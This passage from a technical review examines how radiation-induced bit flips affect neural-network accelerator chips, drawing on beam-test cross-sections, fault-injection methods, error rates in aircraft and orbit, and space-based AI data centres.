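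y_c = b_c + Σᵣ aᵣ w_rc

where aᵣ is the activation entering row r, w_rc is the weight in that row and column, and b_c is a constant. The total needs 32 bits because it adds up many products. The chip then divides it by a power of two, rounds it and limits it to the range from −128 to 127, so that it fits in 8 bits again.

A worked example shows why the 32-bit registers are the weak point. If the total is 5,000 and the chip divides it by 128, the rounded result is 39. A flip in any of the lowest six bits leaves the result at 39. A flip in one of the next eight bits changes it by between 1 and 64. A flip in any of the top 18 bits sets it to 127 or −128, the limits of the 8-bit range. More than half of the possible flips therefore cause an extreme error, although the 8-bit limit keeps that error far smaller than it could be in floating point.

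The simulation results are broadly consistent with this. The team injected one fault per run into a random bit of a chosen register and compared the answer with that of a fault-free run. The most sensitive register was the accumulator, which collects the 32-bit total for a column and holds its value longer than the other registers do. Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the chosen class. The table gives the highest probability, across all registers, that a fault changed the chosen class.

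| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance of a changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet with colour input | Photographs in ten classes | 70.8% | About 30% |

These probabilities apply once a fault has hit the register, so they are not error rates in flight. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the low figure for LeNet on digits to its greater redundancy, and the high figure on photographs to its lower accuracy, which leaves smaller margins between classes. The second explanation fits the fog example above, but the two LeNet tests also used different pictures and slightly different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of accuracy. The experiment covered only data registers, so it provides little evidence about crashes.

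### One value, a row, a column or a block

The number of wrong values a fault produces depends on where it strikes. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulated an 8-by-8 array of units in a different arrangement, where each running total stays in its unit and the weights move from left to right. Each row of the result describes one feature, such as a type of edge, at several places in the image, and each column describes several features at one place.

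A bit flip in a running total corrupts one value, but a flip in a moving weight corrupts the products in that unit and in every unit to its right, because the weight is passed along the row. If the weight is wrong by 0.64 and the next three activations are 0, 0.5 and 1, the errors are 0, 0.32 and 0.64, so the zero activation masks the fault in only one unit. In the image classifier ResNet50, about 70 percent of weight faults in the first column of units affected the layer's output, compared with roughly 40 percent in the last column, where there were no more units to the right.

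A single flipped control bit can corrupt the totals in a column of the array. One bit in each unit makes it pass its total to the unit below, which should happen only when the array loads or unloads data. If a particle sets this bit during a calculation, the unit replaces its total with the one from above and passes the wrong instruction down, so every unit below also replaces its total. Another control bit marks incoming data as valid. If that bit flips to 0, the unit only skips one product. Faults in the control bits changed ResNet50's answer in about 1 percent of cases in the top row and 0.4 percent in the bottom row.

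Many studies skip this hardware detail and flip bits directly in the network's software variables, which is simpler but can be misleading. Across ten networks, software injection changed the chosen class in 2.98 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.55 percent in the hardware simulation. Software injection also makes comparisons between networks less reliable. DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, appeared ten times as vulnerable as GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, under software injection, but only 1.5 times as vulnerable in the hardware simulation. The simulation covers only the array, so its results exclude strikes on the chip's main memories.

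*Thinking Inside the Box* (Coelho, Sadati and colleagues, 2026) tested tensor processing units, AI chips built around systolic arrays, in neutron, proton and heavy-ion beams. Faults corrupted localized rectangular regions of a layer's output, rather than the single bits that conventional fault models assume. One plausible cause is that a chip divides a large calculation into tiles that fit its array, so a fault in the logic that moves or schedules a tile can damage all of it. In an image network, corruption of this kind could disturb several features at several neighbouring places. That is much closer to Rech's bad patch in a picture than to his single bad pixel, and later layers are less likely to mask it.

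A beam test alone cannot easily identify the source of such a block because, as Jonckers's team points out, few of the signals inside a chip are visible from outside during irradiation. A simulation makes every register visible, but researchers must choose which faults to simulate. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, due to appear at the supercomputing conference SC. They exposed tensor processing units to neutrons, as on Earth, and to protons, as in orbit. They then used hardware simulation and software fault injection to trace errors from the silicon to the network's output, and identified error patterns that lead to wrong predictions. If a pattern from the beam matches one that the simulation produces only for a certain control bit, engineers have a good reason to protect that bit first.

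## What have beam tests and fault injection measured?

Researchers run neural networks on real chips in particle beams to measure how often particles flip bits. A hardware simulation can trace a flipped bit through a chip, but it cannot measure that rate. Fault injection is cheaper than beam testing, but its results depend on which faults the researchers assume.

### A beam test, step by step

1. With the beam off, the team runs the network on a fixed set of inputs and stores the correct outputs.
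2. An accelerator fires protons, neutrons or heavier ions at the chip while it processes the same inputs again. Instruments measure the flux, the number of particles that cross each square centimetre per second.
3. A computer outside the beam compares each output with the stored one. It records wrong outputs and restarts the chip after a crash.
4. The team adds up the flux over the time the chip was working. The total is the fluence Φ, in particles per square centimetre. Dividing the number of errors N by the fluence gives the cross-section:

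σ = N/Φ

Suppose a chip makes 10 errors in 1,000 seconds at a flux of 10 million particles per square centimetre per second. The fluence is the flux multiplied by the time, or 10¹⁰ particles per square centimetre. The cross-section is the number of errors divided by the fluence, or 10⁻⁹ cm² (0.1 square micrometres). The chip makes as many errors as it would if it contained one target of that area and every particle that hit it caused an error.

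Errors occur at random, so a small count gives only a rough estimate of the cross-section. With 10 errors at a fluence Φ of 10¹⁰ particles/cm², the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ cm². A test with no errors doesn't prove that the chip is immune, because the true cross-section could still be as high as about 3/Φ.

The neutron flux at ChipIr, a British neutron source, is about a billion times the natural one, according to *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment* (Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues, 2021). One second there delivers as many neutrons as about 30 years on the ground. Because beams are so much more intense than natural radiation, flipped bits can build up in memory much faster than they would in use. Frequent reloading of the network can prevent this buildup, but it also cuts short any lasting error,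 so the test cannot show how long that error would have persisted.

### Five AI chips in the beam

Google is studying whether its AI processors could work in satellites, so Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested Trillium, one of the company's tensor processing units, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the RK3588, a chip with a section dedicated to neural networks, in *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*. Badat (2025) studied Intel's Myriad X, a vision chip, in *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*.

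The other two tests used chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. *Radiation Effects on the AMD Versal Running an Automatic Modulation Classification Model* (Howe, 2026) tested a network that identifies how a radio signal carries its data. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues, 2026) tested a spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of numbers, on a PolarFire chip. The PolarFire is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) that stores its circuit layout in flash memory, which resists radiation, whereas many other FPGAs use static memory, where particles can rewrite the layout.

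| Chip | Particles | Workload | Outcome | Cross-section (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium | Protons, 67 MeV | Memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer network | Uncorrectable memory error, about one per 44 rad | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trillium | Same | Same | Failure in logic or on-chip memory, about one per 150 rad | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Trillium | Same | Same | SEFI, about one per 5,000 rad | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
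| Trillium | Same | One test run | Silent memory corruption, about one per 107 rad | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Trillium, revised figure | Same | Transformer network | Silent corruption, about one per 17 rad | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| RK3588 | Neutrons | Object recognition | 14,018 soft errors, nearly all of them changes in accuracy or speed | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Myriad X | Protons, 66 MeV | YOLOv7-tiny and a one-layer test network | Several kinds of single-event effect | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ |
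| Versal | Protons | Classifying radio signals | Silent corruption | 1.85 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Versal | Same | Same | Detected unrecoverable error | 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| PolarFire | Neutrons | Spiking network reading handwritten digits | 492 flipped bits in stored weights | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

MeV is a unit of particle energy equal to a million electronvolts. The RK3588 value is 14,018 errors divided by a fluence of 8.25 billion neutrons per square centimetre.

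For Trillium, the published results give the dose per error. In that beam, 1 rad corresponded to about 9.6 million protons per square centimetre, so one error per D rad means

σ = 1.04 × 10⁻⁷/D

At 107 rad per error, the silent memory errors then have a cross-section of 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The paper gives 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², which doesn't follow from its formula, but the 15 percent difference matters little here.

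A later revision of the paper made a much larger difference. In the original version, the part most sensitive to single particles was the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory packaged with the processor. In the revised version, it is the core logic and on-chip memory, with one silent corruption per 17 rad while the chip ran a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. That is nearly nine times the original rate of one logic or on-chip memory failure per 150 rad, though the two figures may not count the same events. Engineers planning to run networks on Trillium should use the revised figure.

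The server that feeds the Trillium processor probably causes more downtime than Trillium itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one crash per 450 rad from the server's main processor and one per 400 rad from its memory, or about one per 210 rad combined, compared with one per 5,000 rad for Trillium.

Some of the tests also measured gradual wear. Trillium's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, but all other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose given to a single Trillium chip. The Myriad X stopped working at about 65,800 rad.

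Silent errors outnumbered detected ones by about 19 to 1 on the Versal. On the Myriad X, Badat could filter out many of the false detections by processing the network's output. Such filtering works better for an object detector, which may report a box in an impossible place, than for a classifier like Howe's, which always outputs one of its permitted classes.

### Why the chips cannot be ranked

The silent-corruption cross-sections of the RK3588 and the Versal are not directly comparable. The RK3588's is about 900 times larger, but Yang and colleagues counted any change in recognition accuracy or processing time, including improvements, and such changes made up 99.97 percent of the total. Counting only the other 0.03 percent, about four events, gives a cross-section of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². This is lower than the Versal's, but it leaves out the cases in which accuracy fell. A fair comparison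 would need the number of wrong answers on each chip.

The spiking network's cross-section is based on flipped bits, not wrong answers. The network used only 10,240 of the chip's 262,144 bits of weight memory, or 3.9 percent. If the flips were spread evenly, about 19 of the 492 were in the memory the network used. Accuracy stayed close to its initial 82 percent in runs of about 20 minutes.

The error rate also depends on the type of particle. Neutrons, and protons at these energies, mostly flip a bit only when they hit a nucleus, which is rare. A heavy ion can flip one directly, so a much larger share of heavy ions cause errors. *NASA heavy ion tests confirm Sakura II AI chip* (Oxford, 2026) relays the manufacturer's report that its Sakura-II suffered no destructive effects and relatively few temporary ones in a heavy-ion beam. This is encouraging about permanent damage, but the article gives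 no cross-sections, and heavy-ion cross-sections would not be comparable with the proton results above.

Errors per rad are also hard to compare between beams, because slow protons lose more energy in a given thickness of material than fast ones. In one of the Linux tests described below, each 20 MeV proton delivered about 2.4 times the dose of a 58 MeV proton.

A cross-section also doesn't measure how much work a chip does. If one chip has twice the cross-section of another but processes ten times as many images per second, it makes one fifth as many errors per image. Errors per image is the better measure for sorting a batch of satellite pictures, but errors per second matter more during a landing, when the computer has to work for a fixed time.

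### Chips that run Linux

Many small satellites run Linux, so a particle can stop a neural network by crashing the operating system. In *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2025) put three small computers in a proton beam at 20 to 58 MeV and recorded 133 Linux failures. The computers ran demanding test programs rather than neural networks.

| Computer | Failures | Cross-section for a Linux failure (cm²) |
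|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 49 | 2.8 to 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| NXP i.MX 8M Plus | 32 | 0.2 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| OrangeCrab (an FPGA) | 52 | 1.1 to 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The NXP chip has smaller and more modern transistors than the other two, which may explain part of its advantage. But the Raspberry Pi's main memory sits on top of its processor, so it was in the beam, while the NXP's memory was outside the beam. Memon and colleagues therefore decline to rank the three. Some failure counts were also very small. At 40 MeV the NXP chip failed only twice, so its cross-section there could be anywhere from 0.6 to 20 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm².

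About 90 percent of the NXP's failures appeared in the software that reads and writes its storage chip, so protecting the processor alone would probably have prevented few of them. In three of the 133 failures, Linux could not recover because every recovery step needed the storage that had just failed.

The same group later tested a neural network running under Linux. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) used an FPGA to sort small photographs into ten classes. The system stopped seven times, and the fixes ranged from restarting one program to switching the power off and on. On two occasions, the network also gave wrong answers without signalling an error.

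In the longer of these, the network classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test pictures showed a bird. It kept producing results at the usual speed, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings all looked normal. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when it stops responding, would not have triggered. The errors stopped only because the team routinely reloaded the chip's configuration after every 100 pictures.

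Memon and colleagues count those 39 answers as one event, because one lasting fault presumably caused them all. Counting each wrong answer separately would give a cross-section many times higher from the same data. The outputs survived for only 62 of the 92 blocks of pictures, so the team scaled the fluence down accordingly for silent errors, but not for crashes, which it could observe throughout.

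All nine events occurred in a beam about 4 centimetres wide, which covered the memory and other parts of the board, and none in a narrower beam aimed mainly at the processor. This suggests that the memory was responsible, but the team used the wide beam later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so the test cannot establish the cause.

### Three ways to inject a fault

Engineers can inject faults into the network's software, a simulation of the circuit or the chip itself. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) compares these methods with beam tests and grades how closely each one matches reality.

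| Method | What it can disturb | Cost and speed | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inputs, weights and activations | Cheap and fast | Low to medium |
| Circuit simulation | Any register or control bit in the design | Cheap equipment, but very slow | Medium to high |
| In the chip | Memory, registers and FPGA configuration that engineers can access | Needs the chip, but runs at normal speed | Low to medium |
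| Particle beam | Everything in the beam | Expensive, with limited time | Highest |

Software injection works on networks of any size and doesn't require a particular chip. It is good for finding a network's most sensitive layers, but it cannot reach control bits or schedulers because they are not in the network's code.

Circuit simulation can reach them if the manufacturer releases the design. The main obstacle is time. Ruospo and colleagues cite a network of only seven layers that took about 25 minutes to process one input. To measure a failure rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points, engineers need about 10,000 injections, which would take one computer 174 days at that speed. Some tools therefore simulate in detail only the part of the chip that has the fault and run the rest of the network as ordinary software.

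Injecting faults into the chip itself includes the effects of the real operating system and timing. On an FPGA, engineers can also alter the stored circuit layout, as radiation particles do. However, results vary with temperature and between chips of the same model, so averages from tests run on many boards at once to save time may be misleading.

All three methods give a probability that a flip causes a wrong answer, but not how often flips occur. A beam can supply the missing number. If flips in part i of the chip have cross-section σᵢ, and injection shows that a fraction pᵢ of them cause a wrong answer, the cross-section for wrong answers is

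σ = Σᵢ σᵢ pᵢ

The prediction will be too low if the list of parts and faults it sums over leaves something out, such as a scheduler or an error that damages a thousand values at once.

### How many bits does one particle flip?

Any injection study also needs an assumption about how often one particle flips several bits. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* describes an emulator built to test RedNet, a protection method covered later. The emulator takes its error patterns from radiation tests of memory chips. It also maps each weight to the physical memory cells that hold it, because neighbouring bits on the chip may belong to different weights. At most about 15 percent of its upsets are multi-bit, whereas Ma and Bloom, who propose a different protection method called projection healing, assume 33 percent.

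The assumed share of upsets that flip more than one bit can change how effective a protection appears. Suppose a memory can repair one flipped bit in each stored word, and all the bits that a particle flips fall in the same word. The same memory would leave 15 out of 100 upsets uncorrected under RedNet's assumption and 33 under Ma and Bloom's. Ma and Bloom also compare their method with stand-ins for RedNet, but that comparison holds only for the mix of upsets they assumed.

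Percentages like these also depend on whether a study counts upsets, each caused by one particle, or flipped bits. In one example for RedNet's emulator, 164 upsets flip 200 bits: 142 flip one bit, 16 flip two, four flip three, one flips six and one flips eight. Multi-bit upsets are only 13 percent of the total but account for 29 percent of the flipped bits.

### Beams and injection on the same network

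Matana Luza and colleagues compared the two methods on LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits. They first exposed a commercial memory chip to neutrons with no network stored on it and found three kinds of fault. Some bits flipped once, some stuck at one value, and sometimes a block of up to 2,048 addresses went wrong, probably because a circuit shared by many cells had failed. They then stored the network's weights in the same type of memory and ran the network in the beam. Finally, they injected the recorded faults in software.

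Single bit flips alone did not reproduce the accuracy loss seen in the beam. At the measured rate, they lowered the average accuracy of the 32-bit floating-point version from 99.30 to 99.29 percent. In the beam, its accuracy averaged 98.15 percent over runs of 1,000 images. Nearly all of that loss came from one run, in which the network began classifying every image as a "3". The team found no block error in the memory afterwards, so the cause is uncertain.

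Injecting the recorded block errors worked better. Of 37 such errors, seven made the floating-point version wrong on every later image. Four did the same to the 16-bit integer version and one to the 8-bit version. The injected errors also reproduced odd behaviour seen in the beam tests, including outputs that were all zero or not numbers.

The formula above shows why block errors matter even though they are rarer than single bit flips. The floating-point weights fill about 4.1 million bits, each with a cross-section of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm², so the total cross-section for single flips is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Only one of the 50 injected runs went wrong, so the cross-section for flips that change an answer is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² cm². Block errors have a cross-section of 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ cm², and seven of 37 were critical, so the cross-section for critical block errors is 8.5 × 10⁻¹² cm². The ratio between these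 two results is very uncertain because the figure for single flips rests on one faulty run. A critical block error also does more harm, because it spoils every answer until the memory is rewritten.

The injected faults came from beam tests of the same type of memory, so this agreement is only limited evidence for the method. The method saves beam time when engineers want to try another network with that memory, but it cannot predict how a new chip will fail. The method also covered only stored weights, where the 8-bit version did best and lost no accuracy in any beam run. In an earlier test, the beam also hit the memory for the network's other data, and the 8-bit version was the most affected.

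Nijsink and colleagues used the flip rate measured in the beam to set the rate of injected flips in a simulation of their spiking network. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as flips built up in the simulation, but it dropped abruptly in two of the six four-hour beam runs. The team suspects that faults outside the weight memory, which the simulation didn't include, caused the abrupt drops.

Howe also tested one network with both fault injection and a beam. Of the faults he injected into the Versal's reconfigurable logic, 8.05 percent caused a failure. This figure is a probability per flip and his beam result is a cross-section, so they can't be compared directly. If flips in that logic caused all the failures in the beam, the cross-section for those flips would have to be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ cm². Counting the flips in the same beam would show whether injection had captured the main causes of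 failure.

Simple fault injection can either overestimate or underestimate the danger. In the ENFOR-SA simulations described earlier, flipping bits in software changed a network's answer about five times as often as flipping them in the simulated hardware. With LeNet-5 and the spiking network, the simple fault model underestimated the danger. Engineers therefore cannot correct software results with a fixed safety factor, and need beam data from the chip they intend to use.

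No wrong output in these tests steered a vehicle. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a survey, argues that to apply such results to control, engineers must trace how output errors affect actions. The 39 wrong answers in the Linux test took about 0.9 seconds, during which an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would travel about 64 metres. Without the scheduled reload, the fault might have lasted much longer.

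## How often do upsets occur in aircraft and in orbit?

Engineers can turn a cross-section from a beam test into an error rate if they know how many particles reach the chip in use. If φ is the number of particles that cross each square centimetre per hour, the expected number of errors per hour is

r = σφ

The flux φ is hundreds of times higher in a cruising airliner than on the ground. In orbit, it can change greatly within a few minutes.

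### Neutrons at cruising altitude

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons. When one hits the upper atmosphere, it breaks up nuclei in the air and sets off a shower of further particles, including neutrons. The neutron flux peaks about 18 to 20 kilometres up, well above where airliners fly, and decreases below that as the air absorbs the neutrons.

On the ground, the neutron flux is low. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, exposed small Google AI chips to 3.41 × 10¹² fast neutrons per square centimetre, which they equate with more than 30 million years of natural exposure. That works out at about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. IEC 62396, the international standard on radiation effects in avionics, gives a typical value of about 6,000 at 40,000 feet over middle latitudes,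 some 460 times as many.

Between those heights, the flux depends mainly on how much air lies above the aircraft, and therefore on the air pressure P in hectopascals. A formula that fits both figures is

φ = 13 exp((1013 − P)/134)

The table applies it to a landing network with 9.9 million 8-bit weights, assuming that each bit is as sensitive as those in the PolarFire chip's weight memory, which had a cross-section of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit.

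| Altitude | Fast neutrons per cm² per hour | Average time between flipped bits in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 13 | 60,000 hours (7 years) |
| 10,000 feet | 140 | 5,700 hours |
| 20,000 feet | 770 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 feet | 2,600 | 300 hours |
| 40,000 feet | 6,000 | 130 hours |

Most of these flips would not change the network's output. The type of memory matters as much as the altitude. In the memory chip that Matana Luza and colleagues tested with LeNet-5, each bit was about 550 times less likely to flip. If the same weights were stored in that chip, a single-bit flip would occur about once every 73,000 hours at 40,000 feet, though the chip also had rarer faults that corrupted whole blocks of data.

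A landing network runs near the ground, where there are few neutrons. With the more sensitive memory, the chance of a flip during the last 86 seconds of an approach is about one in two million. But if the computer loads the weights before take-off, they stay in memory during the cruise, and after eight hours at 40,000 feet the chance that one has flipped is about 6 percent. Reloading the weights from a protected copy just before the approach would remove nearly all of that risk.

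Slow neutrons can also flip bits if a chip contains boron-10, whose nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two charged fragments. Fuel and passengers slow neutrons down, so the number of slow neutrons inside an airliner depends partly on its load. Rech Junior and colleagues tested the Google chips with both slow and fast neutrons.

### Latitude and the Sun

The Earth's magnetic field deflects many cosmic rays near the equator but fewer near the magnetic poles. At cruising altitude, the neutron flux on a polar route is several times that on an equatorial one. A test flight in the tropics would therefore underestimate the error rate on a route from Europe to Alaska.

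Solar activity, which peaks about every 11 years, affects the flux in two opposite ways. Near the peak, the Sun's magnetic field deflects more cosmic rays away from the Earth, which lowers the everyday flux somewhat. But the Sun also produces more storms then, and a few of these send out protons fast enough to create showers of neutrons in the atmosphere. Such a storm can raise the flux at cruising altitude many times over, usually for hours at most and mainly at high latitudes.

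If a storm raised the flux tenfold for two hours, an aircraft at 40,000 feet with the network in the table would have about a 14 percent chance of a flipped weight in that time, instead of 1.5 percent. Those two hours would add very little to the total number of errors in a year of flying. The greater danger is that a storm affects many aircraft at once and can upset several computers on the same aircraft within a short time, which makes it riskier to assume that only one will fail.

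### Orbits and shielding

A satellite has no air above it, so the original particles hit it directly. In low Earth orbit, the planet's magnetic field still deflects many cosmic rays but also traps protons in a belt around the planet. The belt comes closest to the ground over the South Atlantic, and a satellite in low orbit receives much of its dose during short passes through that region.

These bursts don't show up in an average rate. If a satellite received 90 percent of its dose in 5 percent of the time, its error rate during those passes would be 18 times the average. A spacecraft that relies on a neural network to approach another could schedule the last few metres outside such passes.

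Satellites that cross the polar regions are also more exposed to solar storms than those that stay near the equator. Geostationary satellites, about 36,000 kilometres up, are above most of the trapped protons but have little magnetic protection from cosmic rays and solar protons, and a probe in deep space has none.

Shielding stops slow particles better than fast ones. Ten millimetres of aluminium stops protons below about 50 MeV, but the 67 MeV protons in Google's test could pass through about 18 millimetres. A square metre of the 10-millimetre sheet weighs 27 kilograms. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, so launching that square metre would cost roughly $40,000 to $80,000. Each added millimetre also helps less than the last, because the remaining particles are the fastest ones, and some of them create new particles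 inside the shield. An aircraft's thin skin hardly affects fast neutrons.

### One year in orbit for a Google chip

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would absorb 750 rad over five years, or 150 rad a year. This type of orbit passes near the poles and can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight. Dividing 150 rad by the dose per error in the beam gives the number of errors per year for a chip that runs all the time.

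| Event | Dose per event (rad) | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 | 3.4 |
| Failure in logic or on-chip memory, original figure | 150 | 1.0 |
| Silent corruption while running a transformer, revised figure | 17 | 8.8 |
| SEFI | 5,000 | 0.03, or one in 33 years |
| Crash of the host server | about 210 | 0.7 |

By the revised figure, a chip appears to corrupt its results silently almost nine times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of one logic failure a year. SEFIs are rare, but each chip has a 14 percent chance of at least one over a five-year mission.

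Gradual wear is a much smaller concern in this orbit. At 150 rad a year, the chip's memory would take 13 years to reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which it began to show irregularities. In an earlier summary of the work, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Beals (2025) calls the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard", but his evidence for this covers accumulated dose, not silent errors.

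Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the rate of silent errors at roughly one per 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second. The rate per answer rises with the time each answer takes, so if a language model needed 10 seconds per reply, about one reply in 360,000 would coincide with a silent error.

These estimates are rough. The figure for uncorrectable memory errors rests on 203 events, which leaves a statistical uncertainty of only about 14 percent, but using one beam energy to represent all the particles in orbit is a bigger problem. The beam began at 67 MeV and lost some energy in a heatsink before reaching the chip, whereas orbital protons have a wide range of energies. Slower protons each deliver more dose, so the same 150 rad could come from more or fewer particles in orbit than in the beam. Cosmic rays also include heavy ions, which contribute little to the dose but can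 easily flip bits, and the proton test did not measure their effect. The calculation also spreads the dose evenly over the year, while real errors would cluster over the South Atlantic and during solar storms.

### The A320 event of 30 October 2025

A recent incident shows what corrupted data could do to an aircraft, although no neural network was involved. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost height while the autopilot stayed engaged. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

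Airbus announced on 28 November that its analysis of the event showed that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspect unit was an elevator and aileron computer, which runs conventional software. In an emergency directive, EASA called a malfunction of this computer a "possible contributing factor". About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix. For most of them, airlines reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

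Changing the software cannot reduce the number of particles that hit a computer, so if the radiation explanation is right, the earlier version presumably detects or tolerates corrupted data that the newer one let through. With a neural network too, a software update could make the aircraft more vulnerable to upsets even if the chip and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

Specialists in space weather, including Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, doubted the solar explanation because the Sun was not unusually active that day. A strong solar storm reached the Earth on 11 November 2025, but that was 12 days after the event. A cosmic ray from outside the solar system could have flipped a bit instead. Airlines could reroute flights during a solar storm, but rerouting would not avoid ordinary cosmic rays, which are present on every flight.

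The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation, and its investigations often take one to two years. The radiation explanation comes from Airbus's analysis, not from an NTSB finding of probable cause. It may be hard to prove, as it was for the Qantas flight of 2008, because a flipped bit leaves no trace once the computer restarts.

Faults this rare are also hard to find by testing. A computer fault that occurs once in 10 million flight hours would have a 0.1 percent chance of occurring during 10,000 hours of testing, but it would occur about twice a year across a fleet of 6,000 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day.

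### What AI hardware in orbit has shown

Much larger networks have run in orbit since Φ-Sat-1's cloud detector. In 2025, the company Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a processor designed for data centres, and ran Google's Gemma language model on it, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*.

Google launched a test satellite, built with the satellite company Planet, on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's tensor processing units. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) reports that Google had made contact with the satellite and planned to collect data on radiation, heat and physical stress over the following weeks.

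Google's Suncatcher satellite took about three weeks to prepare for use. Google then sent a prompt to a Gemma 4 model on board, which returned a haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). The team also asked the model for limericks and a report on the condition of the onboard systems.

| Mission | What the operator or press reported | Error rate in orbit |
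|---|---|---|
| Φ-Sat-1, 2020 | The network sorted its first images correctly | None in ESA's announcement |
| Starcloud, 2025 | An H100 ran Gemma | None in Information Age's account |
| Google's satellite, 2026 | One processor at a time ran Gemma 4 | None in the reports of the first replies |

In October, Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) noted that Google had not yet published figures on the chips' performance in orbit. The haiku came after that article. The Vanguard USA lists radiation as a subject for the next round of tests. Information Age nevertheless claims that the satellite has confirmed the viability of large AI data centres in space.

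A successful reply from the satellite is very weak evidence about how often radiation causes errors. The satellite generates up to 1 kilowatt and can run only one processor at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. At 150 rad a year, the processor would absorb about 0.006 rad in that time. At the beam test's rate of one silent error per 17 rad, about one session in 3,000 would contain a silent error. Even if the chip were 100 times as sensitive, about 97 percent of sessions would have none. A silent error might also change one word of a poem without anyone noticing.

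Google could measure the error rate in the same way as in a beam test, but if the satellite ran four sessions a day, it would take about two years on average to produce one silent error and 20 years to produce ten. Thinner shielding, a solar storm or a higher error rate than expected would shorten the wait. A short test with no errors could rule out a severe problem but could not confirm the beam figure. The satellite can provide evidence on cooling sooner, because cooling affects every session. Information Age reports that the processors must pause every 15 minutes to shed heat.

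### Planned data centres in orbit

Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 and connect them by laser. Its long-term design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre and sharing large computing tasks. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The Vanguard USA reports that these would also have laser links but would fly too far apart to share processing effectively. Starcloud and Cowboy Space expect each satellite to run neural networks by itself. In March 2026, Nvidia, which supplied Starcloud's processor, announced Vera Rubin Space-1, a computing module for orbital data centres.

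The effect of an upset depends on how closely the satellites work together. If each one answers separate requests, a silent error normally makes one answer wrong, or several if it corrupts a stored weight. When many processors train one network, they repeatedly combine their results, so a wrong result from one can alter the weights on all of them. At 8.8 silent errors per chip per year, 1,000 processors would produce about one an hour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider their measured rate probably acceptable for inference but say that its effect on training needs more study.

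Permanent failures are also harder to handle in orbit. Technicians on Earth replace faulty processors by hand, but Google's simplest solution for space is to launch spares. The spares add mass, and Google expects orbital computing to become economical only if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps around 2035. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could reach the cost and launch rate needed for meaningful growth within three to five years if its development stays roughly on track.

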